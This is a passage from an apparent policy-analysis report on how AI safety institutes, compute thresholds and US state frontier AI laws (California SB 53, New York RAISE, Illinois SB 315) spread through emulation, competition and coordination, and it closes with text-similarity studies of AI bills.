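The EU had begun designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, before any safety institute existed. The Commission gave the AI Office its safety-institute duties only when the network was announced, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which calls the office an outlier. Singapore's centre received its founding grant in 2022, also before the Bletchley summit. Both organisations had their own origins, and only the added safety-institute role came from abroad.

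China's association is the clearest case of a borrowed label. It joins universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under a ministry, and its backers call it China's version of an AI safety institute. A document from its launch lists evaluation, research and standard-setting as the work of such institutes, which largely matches the functions Britain had announced in 2023. But Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association itself tests models, although some of its members do. Its website appeared to exist only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", reversing the order in Chinese. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. It has since done a little domestic work. In July 2025 Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its auspices, though AI Frontiers' *Is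 China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was not among them.

The Brussels effect can't explain the spread of these institutes, because an institute without regulatory power gives firms no rule to apply worldwide. The EU AI Office does have rules to enforce, but the other members' institutes don't. Market incentives might even have produced fewer institutes, because a company that has already let British experts test a model gains little from a second test in Tokyo.

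### Why the followers followed

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, many governments faced a technology that few of their officials could assess. That shared problem could have led them to hire technical experts independently, but it does not explain why they chose the same name within months of each other. The contacts between them are also well documented. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes, although their study does not try to explain why the model spread.

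Learning from results played little part at first because there were hardly any. The American institute was announced at the same summit as the British one, and Japan's followed three months later. The British evaluation results that Araujo and colleagues single out appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before the leaders signed in Seoul. Governments could learn from Britain that a state can recruit top AI researchers quickly, but not that government testing makes AI safer. According to CFG, the British taskforce published its first progress report after 81 days, having hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience in leading laboratories.

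Germany had much more evidence to go on when its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) says that the plan draws inspiration from Britain's institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. There was also concern at home, where Germans were debating whether criminals could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against the country's banks.

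A government that learns from another's experience should also correct known faults. The best-known fault of the British institute is that it can't compel a company to hand over a model or fix the problems its tests reveal. Germany nevertheless plans a body without regulatory powers. This may be a considered choice, because German interest groups argue that developers will cooperate more readily with an institute that is clearly separate from the regulators. Wählisch would keep the separation but wants the government to decide in advance which authority acts when the researchers find a serious threat.

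Emulation fits the first two years better. Governments adopted the name and the general form before anyone could judge the results, and some gave the role to organisations they already had. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that people were already calling this the "Bletchley effect" by June 2024. But it argues for an Indian institute partly on the practical ground that one would keep India involved in international talks on AI safety. In July 2024 two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, argued publicly that China needed an institute to take part in the growing network, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, think Beijing backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

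Wanting to take part in international discussions is a more concrete motive than wanting to look modern. It also gives a government reason to set up an inexpensive body that deals mainly with foreign counterparts, as China did. But an institute was neither necessary nor sufficient for joining the network. Kenya joined without one, and China was still not a member in 2026.

CFG favours competition as an explanation, arguing that each country's wish to shape AI governance in its own way produced "positive competitive dynamics". That is plausible, since whoever writes the testing standards can affect foreign firms' costs. CSIS advised the United States to lead the network partly for this reason, since American officials would sit beside the EU office drafting codes for American companies. But CSIS's argument is about how to use an institute that already exists. CFG names no government that founded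 one because a rival had, and China, whose companies are the main challengers to American ones, was among the later adopters.

There is no sign that any government was coerced into founding an institute. The Seoul statement contains no penalties, and Italy, which signed it, was still missing from Wählisch's list more than two years later. When the network launched, the United States offered $3.8 million for AI work in countries that received American aid, but the fact sheet mentions no requirement that they create an institute.

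American pressure came later and had a different target, the British institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. Washington could interrupt the institute's work by talking to the companies, so it had no need to oppose the institute's existence.

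### Agreement at summits

None of the four mechanisms quite covers what happened in Seoul, because governments at a summit can agree on a common course instead of reacting to one another's earlier choices. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders supported efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and promised to nurture networks between them.

The timing of the announcements suggests that the summits mattered. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, and South Korea announced its plans in Seoul. France and India presented theirs in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and China launched its association at a side event in Paris. Pralle and colleagues treat Germany's 2026 decision as implementing what it had signed in 2024.

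But a summit may only have set the date for announcing something a government already intended to do. Signing the statement of intent also didn't determine which governments acted. Italy signed but did not follow through, while India and China launched counterparts without signing. The statement was worded loosely enough to cover almost any public body doing safety research, which helps to explain why Canada, France and India could divide the work among several existing organisations.

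Coordination had a technical purpose. Before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and found that small differences in method could change the results. If every institute tests in its own way, their findings can't be compared, so each has a reason other than prestige to adopt the others' methods.

### What happened when the leaders changed the name

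If other governments had been copying the name that Britain and the United States used, we would expect them to have changed it when those two countries did. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" about a year after founding its institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the Trump administration's campaign to rename AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign.

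Few other governments renamed their institutes. Singapore and Canada still called theirs safety institutes in mid-2026. Germany's choice of name is harder to interpret because the German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Wählisch translates the name as "AI Security Institute", while Pralle and colleagues write "Safety and Security". The initial German team covers both, with the cybersecurity agency responsible for security and the network regulator for safety.

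In Britain the new word described work that the institute was already doing. Its evaluations in 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, models acting autonomously, and attempts to get around safeguards. The American body changed more. ARI, an advocacy group, saw the first renaming as a continuation of the core mission, and the centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks also include assessing adversaries' systems, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. It also became less open for a time. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to have it resume publishing its evaluations.

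The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. Earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, so the members may have wanted a name that the US government could accept. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* instead attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities.

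The network's work had also narrowed. In 2024 it announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes, along with work on model testing and risk assessment. Its first best-practice document, completed in 2026, covers how to design, run and report evaluations. The document builds on guidance from NIST, the American centre's parent agency, so members were still borrowing one another's methods after they had taken different names.

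## How did compute thresholds and frontier AI laws spread?

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are a good place to look for copying because they contain exact numbers. Most apply only to models above a compute threshold, set as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Chip performance, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

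*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal of these thresholds. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors and tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate this compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Training at this scale also costs millions of dollars, so universities and small firms fall below the threshold. But compute is only a proxy for danger. The article cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a tenth as much in about two and a half years. The article therefore recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and updating it.

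### A number that outlived its source

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener used the same number in SB 1047 and added that the compute had to cost at least $100 million. The bill went much further than the order. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters.

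Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because of its compute threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order.

Lawmakers kept using the 10^26 threshold after both decisions. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included it, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. SB 53 dropped the cost test and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold and revenue test. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, which is too short to show whether 10^26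 was the right threshold. Lawmakers more likely kept it for convenience, since companies and drafters already knew the definition.

The EU's AI Act set a stricter compute threshold than Biden's executive order. It places the heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and the EU AI Office can add models below that threshold if it considers them dangerous. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), Biden's order was a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for these models at about the same time. If so, the EU borrowed the compute threshold from the US and changed its level, which is emulation in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense.

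In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 and about fifteen between that and the European threshold of 10^25. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, a developer would reach the American threshold about a year and a half after the European one.

### South Korea's choice

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a high-impact category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. It also sets safety duties for frontier models, but it left the compute threshold to a decree. The science ministry had to choose a number when both 10^25 and 10^26 were already in use, and it explained its choice publicly. This makes Korea the best-documented case of the transfer of a compute threshold.

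The 12 November press release on the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the ministry set the threshold at 10^26 in view of regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A footnote identifies the American source as California's frontier AI transparency act, SB 53, and contrasts it with the EU's 10^25.

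Two months earlier, on 17 September, the ministry had presented its plans with the same threshold, which Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* attributed instead to a US national security memorandum. Newsom signed SB 53 twelve days after that presentation, so the ministry had settled on the number before California's law existed and cited the law later. Neither account mentions Executive Order 14110.

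The documents leave little doubt that the number came from the United States, but the mechanism is less clear. Learning from results is unlikely, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. The ministry also said that it wanted to promote AI more than regulate it, and 10^26 was the looser of the two available thresholds. Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere met it yet, although Epoch AI's list of models that did includes some released earlier that year. If the ministry wanted a light rule for domestic reasons, it could cite American law as a respectable precedent. Competition could also explain the choice, since a stricter threshold could have put Korean developers at a disadvantage.

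The final decree is narrower still. As Eichen (2026) explains, a model must also be state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The American laws have no such requirements.

### New York changes its model

The RAISE Act's history is unusually informative because the act has two versions, six months apart. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had much in common with SB 1047, a failed California bill. It combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and powerful Chinese model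 released that January.

California then enacted SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition of amendments that rewrote most of it.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in compute; some distilled models | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
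| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 50, or $1 billion | 50, or $1 billion | 50, or $1 billion |
| Ban on deploying dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
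| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | No | Every two years | Every year |

The amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 very closely. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require safety frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. One of the few differences in the framework requirements is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and New York how it "handles" them.

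Coincidence is a poor explanation for the similarities between the California and New York laws. Two states could easily choose a compute threshold of 10^26 independently, since only a few powers of ten are plausible, but these laws also share a revenue test, a number of casualties and an amount of damage. If, for illustration, each of these four details had four equally likely values, two states choosing independently would agree on all four only once in 256 times. New York's legislative history is better evidence. In June its legislature chose a different financial test and a different number of casualties. Six months later the state adopted California's, although the sponsors and the problem were the same.

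New York still made its own changes. It kept the 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, exempted universities doing research, and added the ownership filing. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections. It also covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) suggests this limit may help the law survive a claim that it interferes with commerce between states.

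### Illinois combines the two

Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modelled SB 315 on the earlier California and New York laws. Dolowitz and Marsh call this kind of borrowing combination. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows what came from each state. Like California, Illinois asks how a developer "approaches" its risks, and it protects whistleblowers. The duty to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred matches New York's, as does the ownership filing, including the three contact persons and the fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

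The largest addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation, as would California's SB 53 for part of the summer of 2025, but both provisions were removed before the governors signed. Advocates had therefore already tried to pass Illinois's main departure from the other two laws in both of those states.

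A rival Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules, in which case Illinois would have relied on EU law without copying its provisions.

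By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Massachusetts bill uses the compute and revenue tests from California's SB 53. Michigan's bill instead covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer has spent over $100 million on compute in a year. Michigan's approach is closer to the version of the RAISE Act that New York abandoned.

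### Why the states converged

Legislators in New York and Illinois had little chance to learn from the results of California's SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after Governor Hochul had signed New York's RAISE Act and only about five months before the Illinois legislature passed its bill. Legislators could learn what a governor would sign, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but this information was useful politically and was not evidence that the policy reduces risk.

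Emulation is plausible because California is home to much of the AI industry and often leads other states on technology law. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond the state. But prestige alone does not explain why New York first followed a failed California bill and then switched to the one that became law.

Companies' demand for uniform rules explains the switch better. The differences between the two states' bills raised concerns that developers operating nationally would face a patchwork of requirements. A company that has already written a safety framework for California can publish it in New York with little extra work, but a ban on deployment would have been a new burden. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it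 calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. The theory of the Brussels effect predicts this kind of lobbying, which was missing in Colombia and Brazil.

Companies also influenced the content of the first law. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice passed. At the Seoul summit in 2024, twenty AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic later published a proposal for legislators. Similar duties in three states may therefore partly reflect a common source outside government. However, a common source would not explain why New York changed its casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

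The federal government tried to discourage state AI laws. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it. The administration then recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and in December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. These attempts at coercion did not stop New York or Illinois. They may even have encouraged uniformity, because opponents of state regulation complain about a patchwork of laws and three similar laws weaken that complaint, but this is only an inference from the timing. There is better evidence that federal inaction motivated states. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". Federal inaction helps explain why states legislated,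 but not why they chose the same clauses.

CSIS prefers to call the process coevolution and points out that many of the same people took part in several places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Key state lawmakers also coordinated their bills. When legislators consult one another before any of them has acted, the order of adoption doesn't reliably show who influenced whom. This applies less to New York's amendments, which came after California had enacted its law.

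### What text-matching software can show

American legislators have introduced too many AI bills to compare by hand. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), used software to look for text reuse in 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. It compared them with three model bills, which are templates that interest groups or companies write for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and one reportedly from Workday, a company that sells human resources software.

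The software splits each text into sentences and compares those of at least ten words. Its measure is based on how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. In its basic form:

similarity = 1 − (characters inserted or deleted) / (total characters in both texts)

California's frontier law, for example, uses the phrase "describes how the large frontier developer approaches the following", and New York's replaces "approaches" with "handles". The change takes 11 character insertions and deletions, and the two phrases total 131 characters, so they are about 92 per cent similar. The study used a variant of this measure that finds the best-matching stretch of the longer text. It counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences reached 80 per cent similarity.

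| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

That makes 25 matches, or just under 1.4 per cent of the sample if no bill counts twice. Some are very close. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, for example, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security.

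The dates show why similarity can't establish who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, yet four similar bills date from that year. The committee may have borrowed from them, or all of them may have drawn on an older text. The study also used the latest version of each bill, so legislators might have added the wording after introducing the bill. Workday's model became public only in March 2024, yet three of its matches date from 2023. Pham and colleagues say they cannot explain these matches. Workday may have shared its draft privately or based it on existing bills.

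The software compared each bill with only three models, so the 1.4 per cent figure does not measure how much copying there is overall. It would miss a New York bill that copied a California one, for example. Most of the 1,804 bills dealt with other matters, such as deepfakes, schools or the creation of a task force, so there was no reason to expect them to resemble these models. The researchers also cut the 245 longest bills to the passages around certain keywords, keeping 23 per cent of their text on average, which could have hidden further matches.

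A second study, Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed the text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in their own state or filing duplicates in the same session. Reuse across states and sessions was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a summary of a conference presentation from April 2026, likewise reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

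The frontier laws look like an exception, since they share duties and penalties as well as definitions. They are more likely to be copied than most AI bills because they apply to a few large companies that operate in every state and have a reason to ask for the same rules everywhere. A bill on AI in schools has no comparable group behind it. This exception does not contradict the Georgia Tech findings, because Kim finished the dissertation in August 2025, before California had enacted SB 53 and New York had rewritten RAISE. MultiState also counts only a handful of frontier safety bills each session among thousands on AI, so even wholesale copying among them would barely change an average across all AI bills.
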